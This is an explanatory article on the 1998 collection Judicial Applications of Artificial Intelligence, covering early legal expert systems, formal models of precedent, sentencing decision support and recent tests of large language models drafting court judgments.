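# Judicial Applications of Artificial Intelligence, edited by Giovanni Sartor and L. Karl Branting (1998)

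## The 1998 volume and its case for assisting judges

*Judicial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (1998) is a collection of seven articles about what artificial intelligence could do for courts. Its editors were Giovanni Sartor, then at the Queen's University of Belfast, and L. Karl Branting, then at the University of Wyoming. They hold that research should help judges with their work and help scholars understand how judges reason, rather than aim at an automatic judge, a computer system that decides cases itself.

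Kluwer Academic Publishers brought out Sartor and Branting's volume in Dordrecht, in its Law and Philosophy Library. It reprints a triple issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* (volume 6, numbers 2 to 4, 1998). Sartor had co-edited that journal since 1995, according to Bench-Capon, in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a short history for the journal's anniversary, so the collection came from inside the field's main periodical. The seven chapters, in order, are these:

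- Sartor and Branting (1998), in their *Introduction*, present the theme of the collection in six pages.
- Branting, Lester and Callaway (1998), in *Automating Judicial Document Drafting*, describe a document grammar (a set of rules for building a type of document from its purposes, its conventions and the facts of a case) and use it to write a routine kind of court order.
- Schild (1998), in *Criminal Sentencing and Intelligent Decision Support*, compares ways for a computer to advise on sentences. He prefers precise statistics and advice drawn from similar cases to a system of hand-written rules.
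- Cyrus Tata, in *The Application of Judicial Intelligence and "Rules" to Systems Supporting Discretionary Judicial Decision-Making*, writes about programs meant to help where judges have discretion, the room the law leaves a judge to choose among several lawful outcomes.
- Henry Prakken and Sartor, in *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game*, treat a legal dispute as a dialogue game, a formal model that fixes which moves each side may make and when a side is winning.
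- Philip Leith, in *The Judge and the Computer*, asks what kind of computer support would suit judges best.
- Michele Taruffo, in *Judicial Decisions and Artificial Intelligence*, asks which theory of judicial decision-making a computer model should start from.

The book's table of contents credits the introduction to both editors. The computer science bibliography dblp credits it to Sartor alone in its index of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Volume 6 (1998).

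The annotation service Book News grouped the articles in Sartor and Branting's collection under three headings in a brief notice: prototypes and applications, formal analysis of judicial reasoning, and methodological analysis of judicial decision-making. Most of the doubts expressed in the book belong under the third heading.

### What AI and law could do in the 1990s

The field was young. Its first international conference met in Boston in 1987, and two of the people behind it, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner, founded the journal, which first appeared in 1992. Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues recall in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law: The First Decade* that researchers at the Boston meeting seemed to fall into two camps. One translated legislation into computer rules, and the other modelled the use of past cases. Many people thought the split reflected the difference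 between Europe's civil law systems, which rest on codes, and the common law of the United States, where precedent carries more weight.

The first camp built rule-based expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from experts or statutes. Governatori and colleagues discuss an American tax provision that shows the limits of such programs. The provision lets people deduct the cost of a home office if they use it exclusively as their principal place of business and for the convenience of their employer. A programmer can write those conditions as a rule in a few minutes. But when a taxpayer works partly at home and partly elsewhere, the statute gives no further rule for deciding which place is the "principal" one. Lawyers settle such questions by looking at past court decisions, and the early rule-based programs left that step entirely to the user.

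The second camp worked on case-based reasoning, which solves a new case by finding similar past cases and adapting their outcomes. In *The Judge's Apprentice*, Hacohen-Kerner and Schild describe a prototype for sentencing in Israeli criminal cases and argue that law is an ideal field for the method because lawyers already rely so heavily on precedent. The best-known American programs of this type were HYPO and its successor CATO, both of which dealt with trade secrets. CATO worked with factors, which are features of a case that count for or against a given outcome. Both programs were designed to produce arguments rather than decide cases, and a person judged how good the arguments were.

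By 1992 David Skalak and Edwina Rissland had shown with a program called CABARET that neither approach was enough without the other. CABARET started from the tax rule and used precedents to interpret its terms. If a taxpayer failed one of the conditions, the program could look for an earlier taxpayer who had failed the same condition and won anyway, and cite that case to argue that the condition was not necessary. Governatori and colleagues report that starting with rules and using cases to interpret them has since become the accepted way to represent an area of law.

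None of these programs could work directly from the text of a judgment or a witness statement. Bench-Capon points out that even the neural networks of that decade worked on a prepared list of features for each case, whereas later systems process ordinary language directly. Because someone had to read and code each case before the computer could do anything, the natural product was a decision support system, a program that gives a judge information, drafts or suggestions and leaves the decision to the judge.

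### The hope of relief for overloaded courts

Three years before they launched the journal, Berman and Hafner (1989) explained why courts might want such programs. In *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence to Help Solve the Crisis in Our Legal System*, they described an American legal system with excessive costs, long delays and inconsistent decisions. They proposed two remedies, one for civil disputes and one for decisions that depend on discretion, such as sentencing.

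Their civil example is a home buyer who asks a broker whether a house has water problems. "Not to my knowledge," the broker replies, truthfully. Some weeks after the sale a storm floods the basement, and the repair will cost more than $20,000. The buyer's lawyer can tell him only that his chances are uncertain and that a claim will cost at least $5,000 to pursue. Fifty years earlier the lawyer could simply have told him that he had no claim unless the broker lied. Since then courts and legislatures had given consumers new rights and had often replaced clear rules with open standards, such as a duty to make a "reasonably competent and diligent inspection". New procedural rules also required long and costly questioning of witnesses before trial.

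Berman and Hafner wanted a program to predict what such a claim was worth. They borrowed the method from two researchers, Peterson and Waterman, who had interviewed lawyers and insurance claims adjusters about how they value product liability cases. The program starts from the loss and multiplies it by the chance of winning, by the share of the blame that does not fall on the buyer, and by two adjustments, one for the people involved and one for timing and strategy. With a loss of $30,000, an 80 percent chance of winning, 30 percent of the blame on the buyer, and adjustments of 1.1 and 0.9, the sum is:

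$30,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.1 × 0.9 = $16,632

The rules behind these numbers reflect litigators' beliefs about courts, which can differ from what the law provides. One sample rule adds 10 percent of the loss to a "sympathy factor" if the buyer has never bought a house, on the assumption that jurors will expect less of him.

Berman and Hafner thought many lawsuits would end early if courts offered both sides a figure of this kind, since most people fear total defeat and everyone would save on lawyers' fees. But they noted that lawyers who bill by the hour have little reason to adopt a tool that shortens their work. Insurers were also likely to have such programs well before the individuals who sue them, because the insurance industry had paid for Peterson and Waterman's research. And if everyone accepted the computer's figure, no new cases would reach the courts, the experts would learn nothing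 further, and the law would stop developing. Berman and Hafner considered this unlikely because some litigants would always reject the figure, perhaps hoping that the law was changing in their favor.

For sentencing, Berman and Hafner began with a sentencing information system, a database that judges in British Columbia had been able to consult since late 1987. It held more than 40,000 decisions. A judge entered the crime, the defendant's age group, sex and marital status, and whether there was an earlier conviction for a serious offence, and the screen showed how often each range of sentence had been passed in similar cases. Berman and Hafner found this valuable but limited. They argued that five facts are too few to describe a crime adequately, that the pattern in past sentences may be accidental if judges have been inconsistent, and that the database does not include the reasons for any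 particular sentence.

They therefore suggested adding an expert system modelled on MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis, with the crime in place of the symptoms and the sentence in place of the treatment. Each rule would have a weight. In their sample rules, illegal use of a firearm and possession or sale of drugs each count 0.5 towards the conclusion that the defendant is dangerous to society. When both apply, the second adds half of the remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.75. Under another sample rule, the system would recommend a prison term once the evidence of danger reaches about 0.7, so a defendant with both offences would meet the threshold unless something else, such as regular employment, lowered the figure.

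Berman and Hafner called their firearms sample greatly oversimplified, but it shows that someone has to pick the numbers, and that picking them is already a decision about punishment. They argued that judges should own the rules and work them out together. They expected the main benefit to come from this work, because it would force judges to agree on norms. In their view, appeal courts rarely overturned a sentence as unreasonable because no standard of reasonableness existed.

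They firmly opposed replacing judges with computers, and wrote that no computer would ever sentence a defendant. They agreed with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and critic of his own field, that computers ought not to make judicial decisions even though they conceivably could. But they also doubted that computers could, because judges modify rules, choose between competing rules and create new ones, and no rule-based model of law, however complex, accounts for that. They conceded that the separation between assisting and replacing judges might not hold in practice, since a judge may find it easy to accept a recommendation without examining the reasoning behind it. Yet they thought the law would use algorithms even without computers. Where a statute fixes sentences or child support by formula, human officials already apply an algorithm mechanically, on paper.

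### The editors' position

Sartor and Branting start from the same pressure on the courts and set a similar limit on AI's role, but they put more weight on the nature of judging. The publisher's description of the volume presents judicial decision-making as an area of "daunting complexity" in which legal expertise merges with cognitive and emotional competence. Sartor writes in the volume itself that central legal concepts such as "justice", "reasonable care" and "intent" are "deeply enmeshed in the fabric of ...". He adds that judges must combine the skills of assessing facts, interpreting texts, drawing analogies and following an argument between two sides, and that their decisions in individual cases shape what everyone expects of the law.

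To decide whether a driver took reasonable care on a wet road at night, a judge needs to know what people ordinarily expect of drivers in those conditions, and no statute lists those expectations. A programmer who wanted to express reasonable care as rules would also have to write down a good part of everyday knowledge. This was a serious obstacle for the hand-coded systems of the 1990s.

The editors then argue that judges need help because they face tighter budgets and a growing demand for justice, and are trying to keep up the quality of their decisions with too little time. Even if a machine cannot take over the whole task, it may still take over parts of it. The editors therefore recommend two goals. The first is to build tools that assemble documents, retrieve cases and support discretionary decisions. The second is to build models for understanding how judges reason, including case-based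 reasoning and formal accounts of argument and negotiation. Such models can be worth having even if no court ever uses them. Berman and Hafner had made the same point about expert systems, which they thought were useful for legal theory.

The argument is stronger for some of these tools than for others. A program can assemble a routine order or find a similar case without understanding what reasonable care is. Support for discretionary decisions is harder to defend on the same grounds. If the concepts involved are hard to formalize, a program that suggests a criminal sentence faces the same obstacle as an automatic judge, and the only safeguard is that the human judge can disregard the suggestion. How well that safeguard works depends on how judges respond to such suggestions, which cannot be inferred from the complexity of judging.

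The editors' goals are also in tension. They expect AI to make the judicial process "faster, cheaper, and more predictable" and sentences or awards more uniform, while leaving the judge's discretion intact. These goals are partly compatible, since a judge who learns that colleagues usually impose six months for a given offence can still impose twelve and give reasons. But outcomes can become more uniform only if judges change some of their decisions in response to the system. The editors write of "rational" judicial discretion, which suggests that they would not mind losing some of the existing variation.

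The publisher's description dismisses the automatic judge as an "impossible dream (or nightmare)", a phrase that combines two claims. "Impossible" is a claim about what computers can do, and better computers could prove it wrong. They would not refute the claim in "nightmare", which is about who ought to decide cases. If anything, they would make that objection more urgent, because an automatic judge might then be possible. A person can hold either claim without the other. Weizenbaum, for example, allowed that a computer might be able to decide cases but still objected to its doing so.

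## Two computer models: drafting court orders and arguing from precedent

Two chapters describe detailed computer models, one for each of the editors' goals. Branting, Lester and Callaway built a tool that writes a court order, and Prakken and Sartor built a formal account of how lawyers argue from past cases. Both models depend on writing down what lawyers normally leave unstated, such as the purpose of each passage in a document or exactly how much an earlier decision settled.

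### A grammar for court orders

A show-cause order requires a party to give a good reason why the court should not take some step. In a jurisdictional show-cause order, that step is usually dismissal, because the court doubts that it has the power to hear the case. A typical example is *CASE ANNOUNCEMENT* from Leagle, an online service that republishes court decisions. On its own initiative, the court gives the person who brought the case 14 days to show why it should not dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, and warns that it will do so if there is no answer. In another *CASE ANNOUNCEMENT* from Leagle, the court sets the same deadline and gives the same warning, but addresses both sides and adds a reason, which concerns the filing of the notices of appeal.

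According to the abstract of *Automating Judicial Document Drafting*, programs for writing such documents had been held back because nobody had explicitly modeled how a drafter's goals connect to the text meant to achieve them, or the conventions that a type of document follows. Branting, Lester and Callaway represent both in a tree whose leaves are the words of the document. Some of the other nodes are illocutionary operators, named after the philosophical term for acts that people perform by speaking or writing, such as ordering or warning. Others are rhetorical operators, which stand for relations between passages, such as one giving the reason for another.

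A simplified tree for an order of this type could look like this:

- Goal: find out whether the court may hear the appeal, and dismiss it if not
  - Order the party to respond: "Within 14 days, show cause why the court should not dismiss this appeal for lack of jurisdiction."
    - Give the reason for the order: "You filed your notice of appeal 45 days after the judgment, and the limit is 30 days."
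  - Warn of the consequence of silence: "If you do not respond, the court will dismiss the appeal."

The analyst derives a document grammar by comparing the trees of several orders. Suppose one order contains a command and a warning, and another contains a command and a reason. The analyst can write a rule that an order consists of a command, an optional reason and an optional warning. Under a further rule, a command needs an addressee, a deadline, a threatened step and a ground, which the facts of a new case supply. The program can then write an order with both a reason and a warning, although neither original order had both. Branting, Lester and Callaway derived their grammar from two typical show-cause orders and used it to generate a third.

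A form with blanks could produce much the same words, but the grammar has the advantage that the program keeps the tree after writing the text. *Automated Drafting of Self-Explaining Documents* (Branting, Lester and Callaway, 1997) describes a prototype called Docu-Planner that lets a reader query a finished document about the purpose of a passage or the justification for a statement. In the example above, a judge who asked about the 45 days should get the dates of the judgment and the notice. Branting and colleagues expected this to make computer-drafted documents more credible. They also thought it would help people find and adapt old documents, and compare documents at a deeper level than their wording.

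The demonstration covers only one routine, easy type of order. In a show-cause order, the court asks a question and leaves the answer for later, and the program receives the relevant facts in coded form. In a judgment after a trial, the judge may have to explain why the court believed one witness over another. Success with show-cause orders is little evidence that a grammar could produce such an explanation, and someone would have to analyse each further type of document by hand.

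### Drafting with large language models

A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, removes most of this labour. It needs no hand-built grammar, can use the case file as it stands, and can attempt any type of document. But it keeps no explicit record of the goal or source behind each sentence. If a user asks why a sentence is there, the model generates an explanation that may not reflect how it produced the sentence.

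In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models draft judgments. They collected 3,462 Chinese judgments from 2019 to 2024: 1,650 civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative (disputes with public authorities). They gave each of nine models the opening of a judgment, the background and the court's findings of fact, and had it write the reasoning and the ruling. They then compared the results with the court's own text, using 13 types of measure.

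A full match on any measure scores 1. The score for cited statutes combines the share of the court's provisions that the model cited with the share of the model's citations that appear in the real judgment. The score for sums of money and prison terms falls in proportion to the error, so a fine of 8,000 yuan where the court imposed 10,000 gets 0.8. For the reasoning, another language model extracted the main points from both texts and matched them.

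Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average in all three areas of law:

| Gemini 3 Pro's score | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes cited | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.578 |
| Disputed issues identified | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.789 |
| Reasoning | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.668 |
| Average over all measures | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.677 |

The models were very good at naming the crime, with most scoring about 0.97, but much weaker at finding the legal basis for a ruling. In civil cases DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.698 for its reasoning but only 0.232 for the statutes it cited. It often gave much the same reasons as the court while citing different provisions. Special training in law did not help in every area. LegalOne, a small legal model, came close to the leaders in criminal cases but fell well behind in administrative ones.

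These scores measure agreement with one court, so a model loses points for a different ruling even if another judge would have accepted it. On the other hand, the models started from a human judge's findings of fact, and some of the judgments may have been in their training data. AI companies have released stronger models since the test.

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges, including 16 exercises in writing a full judgment. Four language models marked the answers against the official marking schemes, and the best model averaged 6.97 out of 10. When Pires and colleagues showed a model the marking schemes before it wrote, it averaged 9.96. A high mark was to be expected, since the graders used the same schemes, but the result still suggests that the models can write the required text when told what it must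 contain. A document grammar includes that information for one type of order because a person has put it there.

Some recent systems bring back part of the explicit structure. Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, split the drafting of Chinese criminal judgments into three stages. Their system retrieves statutes and a similar past case, produces a preliminary conclusion with four entries (the applicable articles, the charge, the prison term and the fine), and then writes the judgment. With one small model, it scored 0.709 for prison terms and 0.794 for statutes, compared with 0.677 and 0.777 for a system that went straight from retrieval to writing. A judge could check the four entries before reading any prose, but could not tell from them why any particular sentence is in the document.

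Readers cannot rely on a draft's appearance to reveal its faults. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), members of a Polish examination committee found that answers by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, resembled authentic judicial documents in format and tone. But they thought the models lacked the precision they would expect of a competent human candidate.

Two US federal judges withdrew faulty orders in July 2025 after their staff had used AI. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had issued an opinion in a securities case against the company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the errors the company's lawyers had found. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that nobody had alleged they made, attributed quotations to court decisions that did not contain them, and described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them. Neals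 (2025) explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that his chambers had released an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced a temporary restraining order three days after issuing it. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the case file. He too said that an early draft had gone out without review. Between them, the two orders also misquoted state law and referred to people who did not appear in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

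The 1998 program could hardly have made these mistakes, because it worked from a small stock of phrases and a set of coded facts and could not invent a quotation. A wrong date could still have led it to produce a false order, but a judge could have traced the error to its source.

Both judges blamed the missing review more than the software, but they responded differently. Neals had banned generative AI for research and drafting only by word of mouth, and he has now put the ban in writing. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors objected that courts have more to gain by embracing the technology. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Attaching the cases restores by hand some of the links between statement and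 source that Docu-Planner stored automatically. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) likewise recommends that court staff independently verify everything an AI system produces.

Such checks take time that overloaded courts lack, and the errors have continued. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes judges' own orders as well as filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves.

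### Precedent as a formal dispute

Even a perfectly sourced draft needs an argument for its conclusion, and in common law courts that argument often starts from earlier cases. To describe such arguments exactly, Prakken and Sartor (1998), in *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game*, gave a logical form to the kind of reasoning found in HYPO, the trade secrets program. In his lecture slides, *Formalizing Adversarial Reasoning with Precedents*, Prakken (1998) says their game is meant to test a claim, not to produce realistic disputes.

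In the simplest version, a precedent has three parts. The first is a rule that leads from all the factors in favor of a decision to that decision. The second is a rule that leads from all the factors against it to the opposite decision. The third is a priority between the two rules, based on which side won. The rules are defeasible, meaning a stronger argument can override them.

Take a company that accuses a former employee of misusing a secret recipe. In an earlier case, the company had guarded its recipe (factor A) and the employee had promised in writing to keep it secret (factor B). But the company had also shown the recipe to outsiders (factor C), which counts against it. The company won. With D for "the employee misused a trade secret", the precedent becomes:

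- r1: A and B ⇒ D
- r2: C ⇒ not D
- r1 has priority over r2

In the new case, the company guarded its recipe and showed it to outsiders, but the employee never promised anything. Only A and C are present, so r1 does not apply as it stands. The dispute can then run as follows:

1. The company's lawyer draws an analogy. In the model this means broadening the old rule by dropping one of its conditions. The lawyer removes B, adds the new rule "A ⇒ D" to the dispute, and concludes that the employee misused a trade secret.
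2. The employee's lawyer distinguishes the precedent. This adds another rule, under which the broadened rule does not apply when B is missing. The employee made no promise, so the company's argument fails.
3. The employee's lawyer could also rely on r2, since C is present. The company cannot answer by citing the old priority, because the earlier court ranked A and B together above C. It never had to compare A alone with C.

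The precedent therefore does not settle the matter, because the three parts of the stored precedent are compatible with two readings. The earlier court may have thought that guarding the recipe was enough and that the written promise merely made the case easier, or it may have thought that guarding the recipe was not enough without the promise.

At this stage the employee is ahead, because the two sides have unequal tasks. The company has to establish its claim against all the objections, while the employee only has to prevent that. If the employee wins, the company has failed to justify D, but nobody has proved the opposite. The company could still change this result by citing another precedent in which a court preferred A to C.

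The chapter's main idea is to treat analogy and distinction as moves that add premises. An ordinary logical proof has all its premises at the start, but this game begins with the facts of the new case and some common-sense rules, and the lawyers build the rest of the relevant law from precedents as they argue.

The model can also store a precedent that contains several steps. In one of Prakken's examples, a court has to decide whether a company is domestic before it reaches the main question. The company owns property in the country but has neither its headquarters nor its president there, and the court holds that it is not domestic. A lawyer in a later case can use only the part about the company.

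### When precedents leave a question open

Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, criticise this model and some similar ones for using precedents only to justify a fortiori conclusions. An a fortiori argument holds that the new case is at least as strong as the old one. If the employee had promised secrecy and had also taken a bribe, for example, the company would have everything it had in the earlier case and more, so it should win again. But in many disputes, like the one with only A and C, the new case is weaker in some respect. Prakken and Sartor's lawyers can argue about such cases, but the other side can always distinguish the precedent, so the precedent alone never justifies the conclusion.

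Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, asks how earlier decisions can bind later courts and still leave them some freedom. Horty and Bench-Capon's answer is to record the reason the court relied on, which may be only some of the factors in the winner's favor. The decision ranks this reason above the factors favoring the loser, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

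In the recipe example, everything turns on whether the earlier court relied on A and B together or on A alone. Let E be a new factor in the employee's favor, such as the fact that a competitor already sold a similar product:

| Factors in the new case | Earlier court relied on A and B | Earlier court relied on A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | The company must win | The company must win |
| A, C | The court is free to decide | The company must win |
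| A, C, E | The court is free to decide | The court is free to decide |

In the middle row, this account goes further than a fortiori reasoning from all the factors. If the earlier court relied on A alone, its ruling binds later courts even in a case that is weaker for the company. If it gave the narrower reason, relying on both factors, a later court may decide either way, and that decision adds a new ranking that binds the courts after it.

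The gain depends on knowing the court's reason. Horty and Bench-Capon assume that this reason is clear, but they acknowledge that judges rarely state the rule behind a decision and rarely speak of factors at all. A reader of the opinion has to choose between the two columns of the table, and lawyers on opposite sides will often choose differently. The model shows precisely what follows from each reading but does not settle which reading is right.

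Prakken and Sartor's game also has no judge, only two opponents. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, notes that most such models either have no judge or have one who does little more than regulate turns or declare a claim true or false. He adds a judge and divides the procedure into two phases. In the argumentation phase, the opponents make their case while the judge rules on what evidence to admit and who has to produce it. In the decision phase, the judge weighs the arguments and decides.

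Much of the judge's influence comes from the burden of proof, which has two parts. The burden of production determines who must offer evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. In Prakken and Sartor's earlier argument game, the side making the claim always lost a tie. Prakken points out that in real law the burden can fall on different parties for different issues, and that the judge may have to allocate it.

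He illustrates this with an imaginary dispute over 500 euros. A seller demands payment under a signed contract, and the buyer denies that the signature is his. The judge rules that the seller must prove it genuine, and the seller produces three matching signatures. The buyer then says that he was insane when he agreed, and shows a court document to that effect. Because the document looks official, the judge requires the seller to prove that it is a forgery. The seller's laboratory report arrives too late, and the judge excludes it. The seller then argues that he could not have known of the insanity because the buyer looked normal. The judge accepts the signature but dismisses the claim, because the seller could have checked the court's register.

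The judge introduced the register as a reason, though none of the parties had mentioned it, and the model treats it like any other argument. A judge in the recipe case could likewise introduce a priority between A and C that no precedent supplies, and the losing side could see exactly which step had decided the case. The model gives no guidance on which priority to choose. Where the law allows either, the judge has discretion to choose.

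## Sentencing discretion and judges' reluctance to use decision support

Judges have particularly wide discretion when they sentence offenders, and two judges can lawfully give different sentences for much the same crime. From the 1970s, many Western countries tried to narrow these differences. The US federal government did so with detailed numerical guidelines. Elsewhere, judges and researchers hoped a computer could make sentences more consistent simply by showing each judge the sentences other judges were giving.

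Decision support met resistance from judges, who strongly believed that every case is unique and cannot be compared with another. In *Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems*, Tata, Wilson and Hutton (1996) reject that belief, using an argument the criminologist Roger Hood made in 1962. Hood pointed out that judges also value their experience highly. But experience of old cases can help with a new one only if they have something in common. So cases must be comparable in some respects, and a program can in principle look for similar ones. It is much harder to say what makes two cases similar, and the volume's contributors disagree about it.

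### Schild's case for statistics and precedents

Schild cautiously prefers statistics and similar cases to hand-written rules. According to the abstract of *Criminal Sentencing and Intelligent Decision Support*, a case-based advisory system "could be the most acceptable" option. He had taken much the same position in *Intelligent computer systems for criminal sentencing* (1995), where he reported that he had a case-based prototype ready for testing in Israel's courts.

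Judges might understandably prefer cases to rules. A rule-based adviser has to fix in advance how much each circumstance counts, as Berman and Hafner did when they gave illegal use of a firearm a weight of 0.5. A judge who disagrees with that number has little reason to trust the result. A past sentence differs because a colleague passed it on a real offender, and the judge can read the old case and decide whether it is a good guide to the new one.

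Like Berman and Hafner, Schild thought that the sentencing database in British Columbia recorded too few facts about each case. According to Tata and colleagues, he also complained that it quickly ran out of cases because its variables had no hierarchy. Recording more facts makes matches harder to find. If a database holds 1,000 robberies, ten yes-or-no questions about each robbery allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so a new case will often match one old case or none. Three questions allow only eight combinations, with 125 cases in each on average, but every group then mixes very different robberies. A hierarchy lets a designer keep the detail and still find matches. If no past robber threatened a pharmacist with a kitchen knife, the program can move up a level and look for robberies of shopkeepers with any weapon.

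The 1998 abstract mentions two prototypes under development and testing but doesn't name them. The Judge's Apprentice is probably one of them, since Schild and Yaakov Hacohen-Kerner developed this case-based program for Israeli criminal courts at about that time. Hacohen-Kerner and Schild (2001), in *Case-based sentencing using a tree of legal concepts*, describe a version for robbery and rape. It uses a tree of 371 legal concepts relevant to sentencing, whose leaves are the details a user can enter about a case. The program retrieves past cases with similar details, selects the best match, and applies a formula to it to compute a proposed sentence for the new case.

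In their 1999 article on the program, Hacohen-Kerner and Schild reported a test on 54 cases, which they did not regard as a representative sample. The success rate was "rather high" when the program had found a very similar precedent. That is encouraging, but judges need the least help when they have such a precedent to hand. Senior legal experts welcomed the system, and most of them thought that judges could benefit from using it. Their approval is some evidence that the idea was acceptable, but people can approve of a program without being willing to use it regularly. The formula at the end also brings back part of the difficulty with rules, because someone has to decide how many months a difference between two cases is worth.

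Schild acknowledged a further limit in 1995, writing that sentencing involves an enormous amount of common sense as well as legal knowledge. Modelling both seemed impracticable to him, so he left out the common sense and relied on legal knowledge he had obtained from a senior judge.

Schild later returned to rules for one part of the task. *Intelligent computer evaluation of offender's previous record* (Schild and Kannai, 2005) describes a program that helps a judge decide how much an offender's earlier convictions should count. Schild and Kannai built its rules from statutes, case law and interviews with judges, lawyers, academics and probation officers. Some people think a sentence should reflect what the offender deserves for the current crime, while others think it should prevent future crimes, in which case a long record may matter more. The program therefore lets each judge set the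 numerical weights. Some of the judges who had taken part in the project were testing it when the paper was written.

Adjustable weights let the judge choose the principle, which answers the objection that a programmer should not decide punishment. They also make the advice somewhat less uniform, because judges who choose different weights can get different advice about the same offender. The judges can at least see where they disagree.

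### Tata's objection to separate factors

Cyrus Tata, who wrote the volume's chapter on discretionary decisions, doubted that a list of features can capture what makes two cases alike. He and two colleagues at the University of Strathclyde had developed this objection in their 1996 article, while working on a sentencing database for Scotland's High Court. They thought designers of such systems made two mistakes.

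One approach was to start from the official name of the offence. But a conviction for robbery can follow from snatching a telephone or holding up a bank, so a sentencing judge can learn little from the name about how serious the crime was, which is what the judge most needs to know.

The other mistake was to describe the rest of the case by adding aggravating and mitigating factors one at a time, much as the formal models of precedent do. Tata and colleagues argue that such factors make sense to a judge only in relation to each other and to the whole case. Drunkenness, for example, may make an assault look out of character if the offender has a clean record, but part of a pattern if he has committed five assaults before. A program that gives drunkenness a single value will be wrong about one of these men. The number of combinations of factors soon becomes too large for a programmer to write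 a special rule for each.

One example is an offender convicted on several charges. A typical database records each conviction separately or keeps only the main one, but judges seem to think about the whole incident as a single story.

The article supports this picture with research on how lawyers and judges decide. In 1975 Hans Crombag and two colleagues asked experienced lawyers to think aloud as they solved a legal problem. The lawyers jumped back and forth, and they often reached a provisional answer early and then looked for arguments to support it. Most of the judges in a 1984 study by Andrew Ashworth's team described sentencing as instinctive, using words such as "hunch" and "feeling". Petrus van Duyne found that prosecutors fitted each offender into a simple type, such as "professional" or "social misfit", and picked out the facts that suited it. If judges work in a similar way, the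 reasons they give in court may be a poor guide to how they reached the sentence.

Tata and his colleagues still saw a use for computers here, because a decision that feels like a hunch to the judge can follow a pattern that a researcher can discover. They wanted to find the types of case that judges already have in mind and build the database around them, even where those types cut across the categories of the criminal law. The Scottish prototype tried this in its Modified Approach, which classified criminal conduct purely by its relevance to sentencing. It also had a more conventional method that started from the most serious offence and added details.

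Tata and colleagues argue that the criminal law simplifies cases too, although its fine distinctions may make such types seem crude. By the time a case reaches sentencing, police and prosecutors have already turned a confused event into a charge in standard wording, written to secure a conviction.

This objection is less serious for the part of Schild's proposal that finds precedents than for the next step, in which the Judge's Apprentice computes a sentence. A program can find a useful precedent without thinking as a judge does, and the judge can supply the sense of the whole case when reading it. Some of the psychological evidence also supports Schild's proposal. If people who deal with offenders rely on a few simple types, then a modest number of well-chosen features might predict their decisions quite well.

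If judges sort offenders partly by whether they look like a "social misfit", Tata's alternative, a database built around judges' own types, would make that prejudice official. Researchers could compare the two approaches by showing judges the cases each method retrieves and asking which ones they find similar. The 1996 article contains no such comparison. Its authors were assessing a method they had helped to design, and they admitted that their project had "only scratched the surface" of the research questions.

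### Good programs that nobody used

Philip Leith's doubts were more practical. He thought a program could perform well and still fail because its intended users might see no reason to use it. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) returns to the argument of his 1998 chapter, beginning with MYCIN, the medical program that Berman and Hafner had wanted to imitate for sentencing. He accepts that in its small area MYCIN could help decide which antimicrobial drug a patient should receive. But when its developers moved it to the hospital wards, doctors did not use it. Edward Shortliffe, who had helped create it, attributed much of the failure to experts' freedom to decide how they work, which let them ignore any tool that did not help them work the way they wanted.

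Developers were also slow to notice that they had no users. The team that built DENDRAL, a program for chemists, wrote that users did not always report the problems they were solving with it, and took this partly as a sign of success. Leith thought it more likely that people had stopped using the program.

His main legal example was ASSYST, which the US Sentencing Commission developed to help people apply the federal guidelines. Eric Simon, Gerry Gaes and William Rhodes, who worked on the program, described it in 1991 in Federal Probation, a journal of the federal courts. The guidelines are a grid with 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal record. Each cell gives a range of prison terms, and the judge normally had to choose within it. A probation officer had to find the right cell for each offender by following long and complicated instructions.

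ASSYST prompted the officer for the relevant facts, looked up the tables and did the arithmetic. It could convert amounts of different drugs into a common measure and add them. If an officer learned that a robber had taken $112,000 and not $12,000, she could change that one figure and the program would recalculate everything that depended on it. It could also show the sentencing range under different assumptions.

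"ASSYST has been a success," its developers wrote in 1991. They pointed out that the U.S. Sentencing Commission had sent a copy to every federal probation office in June 1988, that the response was favorable, and that officers reported saving a lot of time. Five years later the Commission abandoned the program. It had informally asked probation officers at training sessions about ASSYST and learned that few used it often, and it decided that the benefits no longer justified the cost of updating it. The Commission's *Guideline Training and Education*, a chapter of its annual report for 1996, mentions only the shortage of resources.

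According to the same chapter, judges and probation officers put 1,341 questions to the Commission's telephone hotline in 1996. The most common topic across its hotlines was criminal history, followed by drugs, and ASSYST dealt with both. So people still needed help with the guidelines, but many preferred to ask a person. The hotline staff could discuss different readings of a debatable rule, whereas a program that mainly does calculations is most useful to someone who already knows which rule applies.

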